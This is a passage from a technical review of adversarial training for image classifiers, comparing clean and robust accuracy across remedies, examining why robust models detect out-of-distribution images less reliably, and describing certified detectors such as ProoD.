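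### Too few training images

A network that does well on training images and badly on new ones usually needs more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robustness can sharply increase the amount needed. In their model, each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points around its own centre. A single training example can be enough for good standard accuracy, but good robust accuracy takes many more. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give the requirement for robust accuracy as n = Ω(√d), so the number of examples n must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of features d.

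A small calculation shows where the extra demand comes from. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the class, and noise with a standard deviation of 5.8. The classifier averages its training examples, after reversing the sign of those from the negative class, and compares new inputs with that average. An attacker may move each feature by 0.5.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
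|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | about 0% |
| 10 | above 99.9% | about 91% |
| 20 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

With one example, the average is badly wrong in almost every feature. On a clean input, these errors mostly cancel because their directions are random. An attacker chooses the direction of every change to the input, so the errors all add up against the classifier. Averaging more examples makes each error smaller.

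In this model, an accurate and robust classifier exists and can be learned with enough data, whereas none exists for the toy dataset of Tsipras and colleagues. The two theories therefore predict different effects from larger training sets. Neither gives a figure for real photographs, because Ω(√d) is a rate of growth, not a number of images. The theorem concerns robust accuracy and doesn't imply that clean accuracy must fall.

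RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard provides a rough test because it lists five models with the same large architecture, WideResNet-70-16, trained with different amounts of additional data. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy measured under any listed attack at 8/255.

| Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 1 million generated | 88.5% | 64.2% |
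| 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Real images from outside CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 50 million from a better generator | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Clean accuracy rose by 8 points and robust accuracy by almost 14. If these networks had already reached a limit like the one in the toy dataset, more images could not have raised both. The training recipes also improved between these models, so the extra images don't account for the whole gain.

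The quality of the images mattered more than their number. Going from 1 million to 100 million images raised clean accuracy by 0.2 points, while switching to 50 million images from a better generator raised it by another 4.5 points.

One finding by Tsipras and colleagues seems to conflict with this. When they trained on small subsets of the data, adversarial training acted as a form of data augmentation and raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. It lowered clean accuracy only as the training set grew. Both findings can hold, because more data first helps the standard model more, and the robust model can catch up once the standard model is near its maximum accuracy.

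### What the TRADES weight buys

With fixed data and a fixed network, a team can still choose how much accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES for this purpose. It starts from an exact identity:

`robust error = natural error + boundary error`

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attack within the budget can push across a nearby decision boundary. If a model mislabels 150 of 1,000 clean images and an attacker can flip 300 of the other 850, the natural error is 15%, the boundary error is 30% and the robust error is their sum, 45%.

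One example of a conflict between clean and robust accuracy is a line divided into strips of width ε that alternate between two classes. The best standard classifier labels every point correctly, but every point is within reach of a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every point the same label has an error of 50% with or without an attack. The example assumes that there is no gap between the classes.

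The identity describes where the errors are but not why they occur. It is useful because a training loss can weight the two parts differently, as TRADES does with β. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten values of β and attacked each model with PGD-20. The table lists five of these values, which are enough to show the pattern. Its last column is the robust accuracy gained since the row above, divided by the clean accuracy lost.

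| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | – |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 6.4 |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 0.5 |

The first points of robustness reduce clean accuracy less than the last ones. A team that wants some protection and cares about clean accuracy should try values well below the common default of 6. At HALO's default of 3, each further point of robustness already lowers clean accuracy by about a point or more, though HALO also depends on β to protect its OOD score.

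Network size shifts the whole trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy. A wider network reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy with β = 1, and 84.9% and 56.6% with β = 6. A standard model with the same architecture reached 95.3% clean accuracy, so even β = 1 lowered clean accuracy by almost 7 points.

Standard adversarial training has no β, but mixing clean images into each batch also trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy, much as lowering β does. When Tsipras and colleagues used batches of half clean and half attacked images on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.7% and robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%.

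### Wider margins than the budget requires

Some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training brings no gain in robustness. If an attacker can perturb an image by at most 8/255, a decision boundary 9/255 away is already safe, and pushing it out to 14/255 adds no protection against that attacker. The extra margin may contain unusual images of a neighbouring class, which the model would then misclassify. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli proposed that adversarial training creates this excess margin, and they introduced the helper examples that HALO later borrowed.

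If this is right, reducing the excess should raise clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy. RobustBench lists models with the same architectures trained with and without helper examples, each using 1 million generated images.

| Network | Helper examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | No | 83.5% | 56.7% |
| PreActResNet-18 | Yes | 86.9% | 57.1% |
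| WideResNet-28-10 | No | 87.3% | 60.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 88.2% | 61.0% |

Both networks gained clean accuracy without losing robustness, which lowering β cannot achieve. The gain was 3.3 points on the small network and 0.8 on the larger one. Different groups trained the models, so other differences between their recipes may account for part of the gain. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the small network gained 0.2 points in the same comparison. Excess margin does seem to lower clean accuracy, but by a few points at most.

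### Larger networks

*Kernels, Data & Physics* also describes theoretical results in which a smoother classifier, meaning one whose output changes less when its input changes, needs more parameters. The leaderboards agree that size helps, though it helps robust accuracy much more than clean accuracy. One group trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with the same 100 million generated images:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
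|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 87.4% | 58.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% |

The ImageNet table published with the RobustBench software includes four sizes of the ConvNeXt architecture from one study, tested against perturbations of up to 4/255. Clean accuracy rises from 72.7% for the smallest to 77.0% for the largest, and robust accuracy rises from 49.5% to 57.7%. Standard networks also become more accurate as they grow, so the 4.3-point gain in clean accuracy doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between a robust model and a standard model of the same size.

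### Mixing a standard and a robust network

A team can also keep both networks and combine their predictions. The simplest way is to take a weighted average of their probabilities, with weight α on the robust network and 1 − α on the standard one.

Suppose α = 0.8, so the mixture gives the robust network a weight of 0.8 and the standard network a weight of 0.2. For a clean photograph of a dog, the robust network gives "cat" 0.45 and "dog" 0.40, which is wrong but close. The standard network gives "dog" 0.99 and "cat" 0.01. The mixture gives "dog" 0.52 and "cat" 0.36, so the standard network has corrected the mistake.

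If an attacker takes complete control of the standard network and makes it give "cat" a probability of 1, the attack still fails when the robust network's probability for "dog" exceeds its probability for "cat" by more than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.25 here. With "dog" at 0.60 and "cat" at 0.25 in the robust network, the mixture gives 0.48 and 0.40, so the prediction is still "dog". If the robust network's lead is smaller than 0.25, the attack succeeds.

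Robust networks tend to be underconfident, so small leads are common and plain averaging would leave many openings. That is probably why the mixtures on the leaderboards use more elaborate rules. One of them, MixedNUTS, compares with the leading single robust networks as follows:

| Benchmark | Single network, clean | Single network, robust | MixedNUTS, clean | MixedNUTS, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
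| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.3% | 70.7% | 95.2% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.9% | 59.6% | 81.5% | 58.5% |

The CIFAR-10 row compares the mixture with a network of the same architecture as its robust half, trained with the same number of generated images. In each row, the mixture loses about one point of robust accuracy and gains 2 to 8 points of clean accuracy, and the gain is largest where the robust network was weakest. No other remedy on the leaderboards recovers as much clean accuracy with as small a loss of robustness. These scores measure only the accuracy of predicted labels, not how well the mixture would detect OOD inputs.

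### The remaining gap

In spring 2026, a WideResNet-94-16 held the record on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy. The leaderboard's standard model, a much smaller WideResNet-28-10, has 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Another robust network, trained with an added sparsity step, scored 75.3% against the standard attacks, but an attack adapted to its design lowered that to 73.1%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the higher figure and therefore names this network the most robust model.

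The ImageNet record at 4/255 is 59.7% robust accuracy, set by a Swin-L with 78.6% clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 2 points higher than that of the standard ResNet-50 on the same list, but Swin-L is a far larger and newer network, so a fair comparison needs a standard model with the same architecture.

Bunzel made that comparison for almost all of the 186 robust models on RobustBench. Many architectures have no published standard accuracy, so for about half of the models he used the accuracy of the most similar architecture. The last column covers only the models for which he had the accuracy of the same architecture.

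| Benchmark | Average gap, all matches | Average gap, direct matches |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

The direct matches are safer, particularly for CIFAR-100, where Bunzel reports a gap of 20.2 points for a model with 75.1% clean accuracy. That implies a standard model with 95.3%, which is the figure he uses for the same substitute network on CIFAR-10, so he appears to have mixed up the two datasets.

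These averages include models from as early as 2018, and newer ones do better. On CIFAR-10, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 87.0% for those published in 2019 to 91.4% for those published in 2024. On ImageNet, it rose from 62.6% to 77.4% over the same period, partly because of better architectures, which also help standard models. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so higher clean accuracy may be possible now.

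The gap also depends on the standard model used for comparison. The best WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million generated images has 92.4% clean accuracy. That is 2.3 points below RobustBench's standard model with the same architecture and 3.6 points below the 96.0% that Bunzel takes from the original architecture paper.

Adversarial training no longer seems to cause a large unavoidable loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. There may still be a small one, since the last big increase in data and network size added only 0.4 points. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have more classes and fewer images per class, so a shortage of data is a plausible reason for their wider gaps. No published result rules out an unavoidable loss on either dataset.

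### What the remedies cost in computation

Neither changing β nor using dropout adds passes to a training run. Helper examples add one pass to the 12 that TRADES needs with PGD-10, and they also require training one standard model.

Training with generated images takes longer, because a network needs many more steps to make use of them, as in HALO's 23-hour run with extra images. Researchers have already generated millions of CIFAR-10 images, but a team with its own data would first have to train an image generator.

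The computation needed for each pass through a network grows roughly with the depth times the square of the width. In a name such as WideResNet-28-10, the first number is the depth and the second is the width. WideResNet-70-16 needs about 7 times as much computation per pass as WideResNet-28-10, and WideResNet-94-16 needs between 9 and 10 times as much. The same ratios apply to every prediction after training.

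The CIFAR-10 record holder, a WideResNet-94-16, trained with 300 million generated images. If it used each image once, with PGD-10 and 12 passes per image, that makes 3.6 billion image passes. HALO's 75-minute run made about 68 million, so a ResNet-18 would need roughly 67 hours on the same GPU. A WideResNet-94-16 does about 90 times as much arithmetic per pass as a ResNet-18, so the total is some 6,000 hours, or eight months on one H100. The same calculation gives about one month for the WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million images. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but the ratio between them is more reliable. The record holder used about eight times as much computation as the WideResNet-70-16 and gained 0.4 points of clean accuracy and 3 points of robust accuracy over it.

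Once a robust network exists, mixing it with a standard one requires no further adversarial training, but the standard network must be good and every prediction requires running both. MixedNUTS pairs a ResNet-152 with a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10, and the WideResNet is likely to account for most of the computation.

A team with one GPU can train a ResNet-18-sized network with helper examples and a million generated images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this gives about 87% clean accuracy, 6 points below the 93.0% that Bunzel lists for a standard ResNet-18.

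## Why ordinary unfamiliar inputs are detected less reliably

More data and larger networks have recovered most of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses on CIFAR-10. There is no sign that they also restore detection of clean out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unfamiliar images that no attacker has altered. Researchers have proposed that detection gets worse because the model becomes less confident on normal inputs, because it misclassifies more of them, or because the training problem is so rough that the network's features suffer. The evidence is strongest for lost confidence. Misclassification explains less of the decline in detection than one might expect.

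### The same detectors on two classifiers

In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) ran three post-hoc detectors on a standard classifier and an adversarially trained one. The detectors were softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis distance, both described earlier, and OpenMax, which adjusts the class probabilities according to how far an input lies from the training images of each class. Each cell below gives the AUROC on clean images, first with the standard classifier and then with the adversarially trained one.

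| ID data | OOD data | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 → 79.3 | 88.5 → 81.4 | 86.4 → 82.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 91.8 → 85.1 | 99.1 → 88.2 | 94.7 → 86.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 → 67.2 | 75.0 → 71.8 | 77.6 → 80.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 71.4 → 74.6 | 98.4 → 81.5 | 93.9 → 75.4 |

AUROC fell in ten of the twelve cases, and by 7.2 points on average across all twelve. The largest losses came on SVHN, where the Mahalanobis distance and OpenMax had separated the house numbers from the CIFAR images almost perfectly.

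The two gains are weak evidence that adversarial training improves detection. OpenMax gained 2.4 points with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, but the same detector on the same classifier lost 18.5 points on SVHN. Softmax confidence gained 3.2 points on SVHN after starting far below the Mahalanobis distance, which reached 98.4% there on the same standard classifier. The comparison gives only one figure per case, so gains of two or three points may just be variation between training runs.

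Mirzaei and Mathis also attacked the OOD scores of all test images, both ID and OOD, with 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255. AUROC was between 0% and 4% on the standard classifier and between 11% and 28% on the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training therefore gave some resistance in return for its worse results on clean images, but every detector still did far worse than guessing. The classifiers that Ledda and colleagues tested did better, mostly 64–68% on photographs, but against an easier attack that altered only the OOD images.

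### Extra training images help standard models only

A comparison of two classifiers could reflect a quirk of one training run. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) compared many more CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks. It measured how well each model's softmax confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100, SVHN and a set of texture photographs. Robust training lowered the AUROC compared with standard training across various training methods.

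Training on additional images improved OOD detection for standard models but gave no similar improvement for robust ones, even though the same images raise robust models' clean accuracy. If lost accuracy were the main cause of poor detection, detection should have improved as accuracy rose.

Two groups of adversarially trained models did not get worse at detecting OOD images. Models trained against ℓ2 attacks detected them about as well as standard models, probably because the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is only 0.5, less than a third of the ℓ2 change that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. Models trained with RATIO, which attacks outliers as well as ID images during training, detected OOD images better than standard models did.

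### Smaller margins and overlapping scores

The logit margin is the largest logit minus the next largest. Standard training keeps increasing this margin on training images because the loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows. Adversarial training computes its loss on attacked images, which penalizes a large lead that an attacker can overturn. The network therefore learns smaller margins, and its output confidence falls. Krumpl and colleagues describe the same reduction in logit margins in their adversarially trained ImageNet models.

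Detection gets worse when the gap between the average margins for familiar and unfamiliar inputs shrinks faster than the spread of margins within each group. Smaller margins alone don't hurt detection, because shrinking every margin by the same factor leaves their order unchanged.

The following invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose the margins of ID and OOD images follow two bell curves with the same standard deviation s. The AUROC is then

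`Φ( (average ID margin − average OOD margin) / (√2 · s) )`

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t.

| Model | Average ID margin | Average OOD margin | s | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 5 | 3 | 88% | 49% |
| All margins shrunk to 40% | 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 88% | 49% |
| Averages shrunk to 40%, s to 58% | 4 | 2 | 1.75 | 79% | 69% |

For the standard model, the formula gives Φ(5 / 4.24) = Φ(1.18), or 88%. For the model in the last row, it gives Φ(2 / 2.47) = Φ(0.81), or 79%. Both values are close to the AUROCs of softmax confidence in the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 comparison above. The model in the last row also wrongly accepts 20 more of every 100 OOD images than the standard model.

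A drop in average confidence on OOD images can look like progress against overconfidence even when detection gets worse. With ten classes and the other nine logits equal, a margin of 5 gives a confidence of 0.94 and a margin of 2 gives 0.45, so the typical OOD image has lost about half its confidence. But many ID images have lost just as much, and the detector can no longer tell them apart from the OOD images.

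A plausible reason the margins shrink unevenly is that some images are much easier to attack than others. A truck seen from the side is hard to turn into anything else, so it can keep a large margin, while a cat that a small change could turn into a dog ends up with a margin near zero. Some ID images then have margins as small as those typical of OOD images. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varies greatly from class to class on CIFAR-10, which fits this account.

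Their calibration results fit it too. The robust ℓ∞ models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 21%, compared with 4% for the standard model, and nearly all of them were underconfident. One model had an ECE of 70%, so its average confidence on CIFAR-10 can't have been above 30%. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10%.

Croce and colleagues then divided each model's logits by a single number, chosen to minimise that model's ECE. This would exactly undo a uniform shrinking of the logits, like the one in the second row of the table. It greatly reduced the difference in ECE between robust and standard models but did not remove it, so the loss of confidence was probably uneven. The ℓ2 models, which detected OOD images about as well as standard models, could be better calibrated than the standard model without any adjustment.

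Compressed margins have not been proven to cause the loss in detection, because no one has published the logits of matched standard and robust models alongside their detection results. Krumpl and colleagues made the nearest measurement, but on models trained with other methods. They plotted the largest logit of four ResNet-50 models for ImageNet images and for photographs of plants and animals outside ImageNet's classes. A threshold on this logit wrongly accepted 31% of the out-of-class photographs on the baseline model, 58% after training with MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and 71% after CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. It accepted 78% after the second-generation TorchVision recipe, which uses both. The recipes also reduced the spread of the features, and the TorchVision model's features had less than a quarter of the baseline's total variance.

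All three recipes raised accuracy, so lost accuracy can't explain the overlap here. MixUp and CutMix train the network to give mixed images mixed labels, which discourages large logits. Adversarial training also discourages large logits, but in a different way.

### How much of the loss comes from misclassified images

An adversarially trained classifier makes more mistakes on clean ID images, and detectors often flag misclassified ID images as unfamiliar. Earlier research on mislabelled training data had suggested that this confusion explains why less accurate classifiers make worse detectors. Krumpl and colleagues tested this by computing AUROC separately for correctly classified and misclassified ID images.

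| Detector | Correct ID vs OOD | Misclassified ID vs OOD | Correct vs misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| KNN | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

KNN measures how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest training images. GRAM compares statistics of the network's activations, from shallow to deep layers, with their usual values. The last column gives the chance that the detector assigns a higher OOD score to a misclassified ID image than to a correctly classified one. For GRAM this chance is about 50%, so its score doesn't help distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones.

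These figures make it possible to estimate how much of the damage comes from the extra mistakes. AUROC is an average over pairs of one ID and one OOD image, so for a classifier with accuracy a it splits exactly:

`AUROC = a · AUROC_correct + (1 − a) · AUROC_misclassified`

Training at 4/255 lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.9% to 63.9%. If the two partial AUROCs stayed the same, the extra mistakes would lower the AUROC of softmax confidence by 0.12 × (90.7 − 67.7), or 2.8 points. KNN would lose 0.6 points and GRAM would lose nothing. Across all 21 detectors, the gap between the partial AUROCs is about 10 points, which gives an average loss of 1.2 points, compared with a measured average loss of 8.6 points. The extra mistakes therefore seem to account for about a seventh of the loss, though this is a rough estimate because the partial AUROCs are averages over all 56 models.

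The remaining loss must come from lower partial AUROCs, and Krumpl and colleagues did find lower ones. In the less accurate models, detection was worse on both correctly classified and misclassified images. The partial AUROCs for these two groups had a rank correlation of 0.87 across the 56 models.

### Accuracy predicts detection only below the baseline

Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers tended to be better detectors only up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, 76.2%, although people often assume this holds at any accuracy. Among models below 76.2%, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Most of these models were adversarially trained, and the correlation for the adversarially trained models alone was also 0.38. The correlation was −0.08 among models above 76.2% and 0.04 across all models.

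A correlation of −0.08 is very weak, though statistically significant with so many combinations of model, detector and OOD set. The safer conclusion is that accuracy hardly predicts detection above the baseline, not that higher accuracy harms it. The clearest harm comes from particular training recipes, such as CutMix.

For models below the baseline, the table compares those that were adversarially trained with those that lost accuracy for other reasons, using results from the same study.

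| Training | Clean accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 3 | 62.9% | 79.9% | 65.7% |
| Images repainted in other styles | 60.2% | 84.7% | 47.2% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 2/255 | 69.1% | 83.4% | 59.0% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo v3), 100 epochs | 69.0% | 84.1% | 50.3% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 0.1 | 74.9% | 88.5% | 44.5% |
| Frozen random filters | 74.9% | 79.8% | 66.2% |

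The model trained on repainted images is less accurate than the adversarially trained model above it, but it misses 18 fewer OOD images per 100. At 69% accuracy the AUROCs are nearly equal, though the self-supervised model still misses 9 fewer per 100. So lower accuracy doesn't fully explain why adversarial training worsens OOD detection, at least at the larger budgets. The network with frozen random filters was trained without adversarial examples, and it detects OOD inputs about as badly as the model with an ℓ2 budget of 3, which is 12 points less accurate.

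Recovering clean accuracy therefore will not necessarily recover detection. The previous section gives only accuracy figures for remedies such as helper examples and generated images, so a team that adopts one should measure AUROC again to check whether detection has also improved.

### A rugged loss surface

Another explanation is that adversarial training converges poorly. Adversarial examples make the gradients of the loss larger and its minima narrower, so training has more trouble settling into a good minimum. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue that this poor convergence spoils the features a distance-based detector uses to compute its score.

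Their remedy builds on sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for wide valleys. Each weight update takes four steps:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss at the current weights.
2. It moves the weights a short, fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss most.
3. It computes the gradient again at this worse point.
4. It returns to the original weights and updates them with the second gradient.

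This resembles adversarial training applied to the weights instead of the pixels. It adds one forward-backward pass per update, so standard adversarial training with a ten-step search would need 12 passes instead of 11.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with two designs for the feature space and measured FPR95 on clean images from six OOD sets. CIDER places the features on a sphere, pulls each class together and pushes different classes apart. Their own design adds a second projection into hyperbolic space, which suits data with a hierarchical structure.

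| Training | Their design, clean FPR95 | CIDER, clean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.6% | 52.2% |
| Sharpness-aware only | 22.8% | 62.5% |
| Adversarial only | 30.3% | 35.2% |
| Both | 22.5% | 44.7% |

The results for the paper's own design support the explanation, since adversarial training raised the share of missed OOD images by 8.7 points and sharpness-aware updates removed 7.9 of those points. The CIDER results do not support it, because adversarial training cut the share of missed images by 17 points and sharpness-aware updates raised it both with and without adversarial training. The standard CIDER model was unusually weak, missing more than twice as many OOD images as the other design, so adversarial training may have helped by correcting some other fault.

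The outcome also depended heavily on the attack that Li and colleagues used in training. The table's results come from training with Jitter, which adds noise to the model's output while searching for a perturbation and shrinks the perturbation once the attack succeeds. When they replaced Jitter with PGD and kept everything else, including the sharpness-aware updates, clean FPR95 rose from 22.5% to 86.6%. With the one-step fast gradient sign method, it was 92.7%. Increases this large suggest that something besides a rugged loss surface went wrong, and that the sharpness-aware updates did not prevent it.

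Sharpness-aware updates add little to training time, so they are worth a trial run, but a team shouldn't count on them. The choice of training attack made a much larger difference in these experiments.

### Larger prediction sets

The loss of confidence also appears in conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible classes. The set must contain the correct class with a chosen probability, say 90%. The split version sets aside n labelled images that the model didn't train on and computes 1 minus the probability the model gives the correct class for each. Q is the 0.9 · (1 + 1/n) quantile of these values. The set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 1 − Q. The guarantee holds if new images come from the same source as the n images.

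Suppose 1 − Q is 0.35 for a standard model and 0.08 for an underconfident one. For a photograph of a horse, the standard model might assign probabilities of 0.97 to horse and 0.02 to deer, so its set contains only "horse". The underconfident model might assign 0.45 to horse, 0.20 to deer, 0.12 to dog and less than 0.08 to everything else, so its set contains three classes. Both sets are valid, but the larger one is less useful. A team that treats a large set as a sign of an unfamiliar input would get more false alarms with the underconfident model.

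Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, measured the average size of prediction sets for standard and adversarially trained models. They used a variant of conformal prediction that adds classes from most to least probable until their total probability passes a threshold. The attacks on the images had a budget of 8/255. MART is a version of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images.

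| Model and test images | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean | 1.03 | 2.39 |
| Standard, attacked | nearly 10 | nearly 100 |
| Adversarial (PGD), attacked | 2.54 | 14.29 |
| TRADES, attacked | 2.49 | 12.22 |
| MART, attacked | 3.07 | 15.26 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that TRADES and MART often produce larger sets than plain adversarial training, and they connect this to the higher entropy of the two methods' predictions. Their results support this for MART, which had the largest sets on all four datasets they tested. But TRADES had smaller sets than plain adversarial training on three of the four, so higher entropy can't be the only influence on set size.

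They also added a penalty of 0.3 times the prediction's entropy to the training loss, and the prediction sets became substantially smaller. This is good evidence that low confidence enlarges the sets, because the penalty acts directly on confidence. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds the average set size to the loss. Neither remedy is designed to improve OOD detection. An entropy penalty could also make the model more confident on unfamiliar inputs, so a team that relies on an OOD score should measure it again after adding the penalty.

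Some later papers report opposite effects of adversarial training on set size, but their claims are compatible because the reported reduction concerns attacked inputs. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites Liu and colleagues for the claim that adversarial training produces larger sets even on clean inputs. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, report that it makes the sets smaller. A standard model's sets are almost useless under attack, so adversarial training improves on them easily. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the standard model's sets already average 1.03 classes, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

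Lower accuracy also enlarges the prediction sets on clean images. The plain adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model classified 69% of clean images correctly, so to reach 90% coverage, its sets must contain more than one class for at least 21% of the images, however well calibrated its probabilities are.

Qian and Xing also show that a team can raise coverage after training by attacking the n held-out images before computing Q. A stronger attack gives higher coverage but larger sets. With a coverage target of 90% and a tolerated range of 87–93%, it shifts the range of test attacks that the sets can withstand towards stronger ones without widening it. Sets that protect against strong attacks are therefore larger than necessary on clean inputs.

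### Which detectors lose least

KNN and fDBD, two distance-based scores, lost less than confidence scores in Krumpl and colleagues' comparison. fDBD uses the distance from an image's features to the boundaries between classes. GRAM was also stable. Averaged over the 56 models, many of which had no adversarial training, GRAM's AUROC was 1.7 points below its value on the baseline model, and fDBD's was 2.2 points below. These scores depend less on the absolute size of the activations, which training changes easily.

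Detectors that clip or rescale activations are riskier. SCALE had the best average rank of all 21 detectors, but its results varied widely from model to model. ReAct performed at or near its best on the baseline model, which has the typical pattern of high activations that ReAct depends on. Benchmarks that use only standard models will therefore tend to overestimate how well such detectors work on adversarially trained models.

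In Mirzaei and Mathis's comparison, softmax confidence was the worst of the three detectors after adversarial training in all four pairs of datasets, even though it lost the least, 5.1 points on average against 9.5 for the Mahalanobis distance. Most of that difference comes from SVHN, where the Mahalanobis distance started near 100% and had the most room to fall. A team should compare the detectors' final scores on the robust model rather than the size of each loss.

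Detectors that learn from the robust features may lose less than fixed post-hoc detectors do. Mirzaei and Mathis trained their detector, AROS, once on the features of a standard network and once on those of an adversarially trained network. On the same four pairs of datasets, its clean AUROC averaged only 1.0 point lower with the robust features, compared with 7.2 points lower for the post-hoc detectors. Much of the information that separates ID from OOD images therefore seems to survive adversarial training, even where simple post-hoc scores can no longer use it.

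The best choice also depends on what the detector is for. Softmax confidence did best on robust models in Zhu and colleagues' tests, which also counted the classifier's own mistakes as inputs to reject. It is good at finding those mistakes, and GRAM can't find them. A team that needs to detect both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs can run two post-hoc detectors on the same model without further training. But if each rejects 5% of normal inputs, the pair may reject up to 10%, so both thresholds would have to be looser to keep the total at 5%.

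## Protecting the detector while sparing the classifier

Much of the loss in accuracy and clean detection from adversarial training comes from teaching the classifier to resist attacks on ordinary in-distribution (ID) images. A team mainly concerned about disguised out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs may not need that resistance. Several designs protect the OOD score in other ways, and each has its own drawbacks.

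### A certified detector beside an ordinary classifier

ProoD, which Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, introduced, uses two networks. One is an ordinary classifier trained with outlier exposure. The other, the discriminator, is a small five-layer network whose only output is d(x), the probability that an input is ID. The final probability of class y is

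`p(y | x) = d(x) · p_classifier(y | x) + (1 − d(x)) / K`

where K is the number of classes. If d(x) is 1, the prediction is the classifier's own. If d(x) is 0, every class gets 1/K.

The formula multiplies every class probability by the same factor and then adds the same amount to each, so the discriminator can't change the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, ProoD's accuracy was 95.0%, against 94.9% for outlier exposure alone.

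The discriminator also limits how confident the model can be. A classifier's probability is never above 1, so the final confidence is never above

`(K − 1) / K · d(x) + 1 / K`

Suppose an attacker alters a handwritten digit until a CIFAR-10 classifier assigns 99.9% probability to "truck". If the detector's output d is at most 0.45 everywhere within the attacker's budget, the final confidence is at most 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1, or about 0.51.

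To prove such a limit on d, Meinke and colleagues use interval bound propagation. It replaces each pixel value with the range an attacker could reach, then computes a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. Suppose a unit doubles one input and subtracts another. If the first input lies in 0.4–0.6 and the second in 0.1–0.3, the unit's largest possible value is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 and its smallest is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. The ranges always contain the true values, but they are wider than necessary because the calculation ignores that both inputs depend on the same pixels.

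During training, the discriminator's loss uses the ordinary output for ID images and the upper bound for outliers, so training needs no inner search. An earlier method, GOOD, applied the same kind of bound to the whole classifier. It needed a shallow network and reached only about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, Meinke and colleagues couldn't get its accuracy above 25%.

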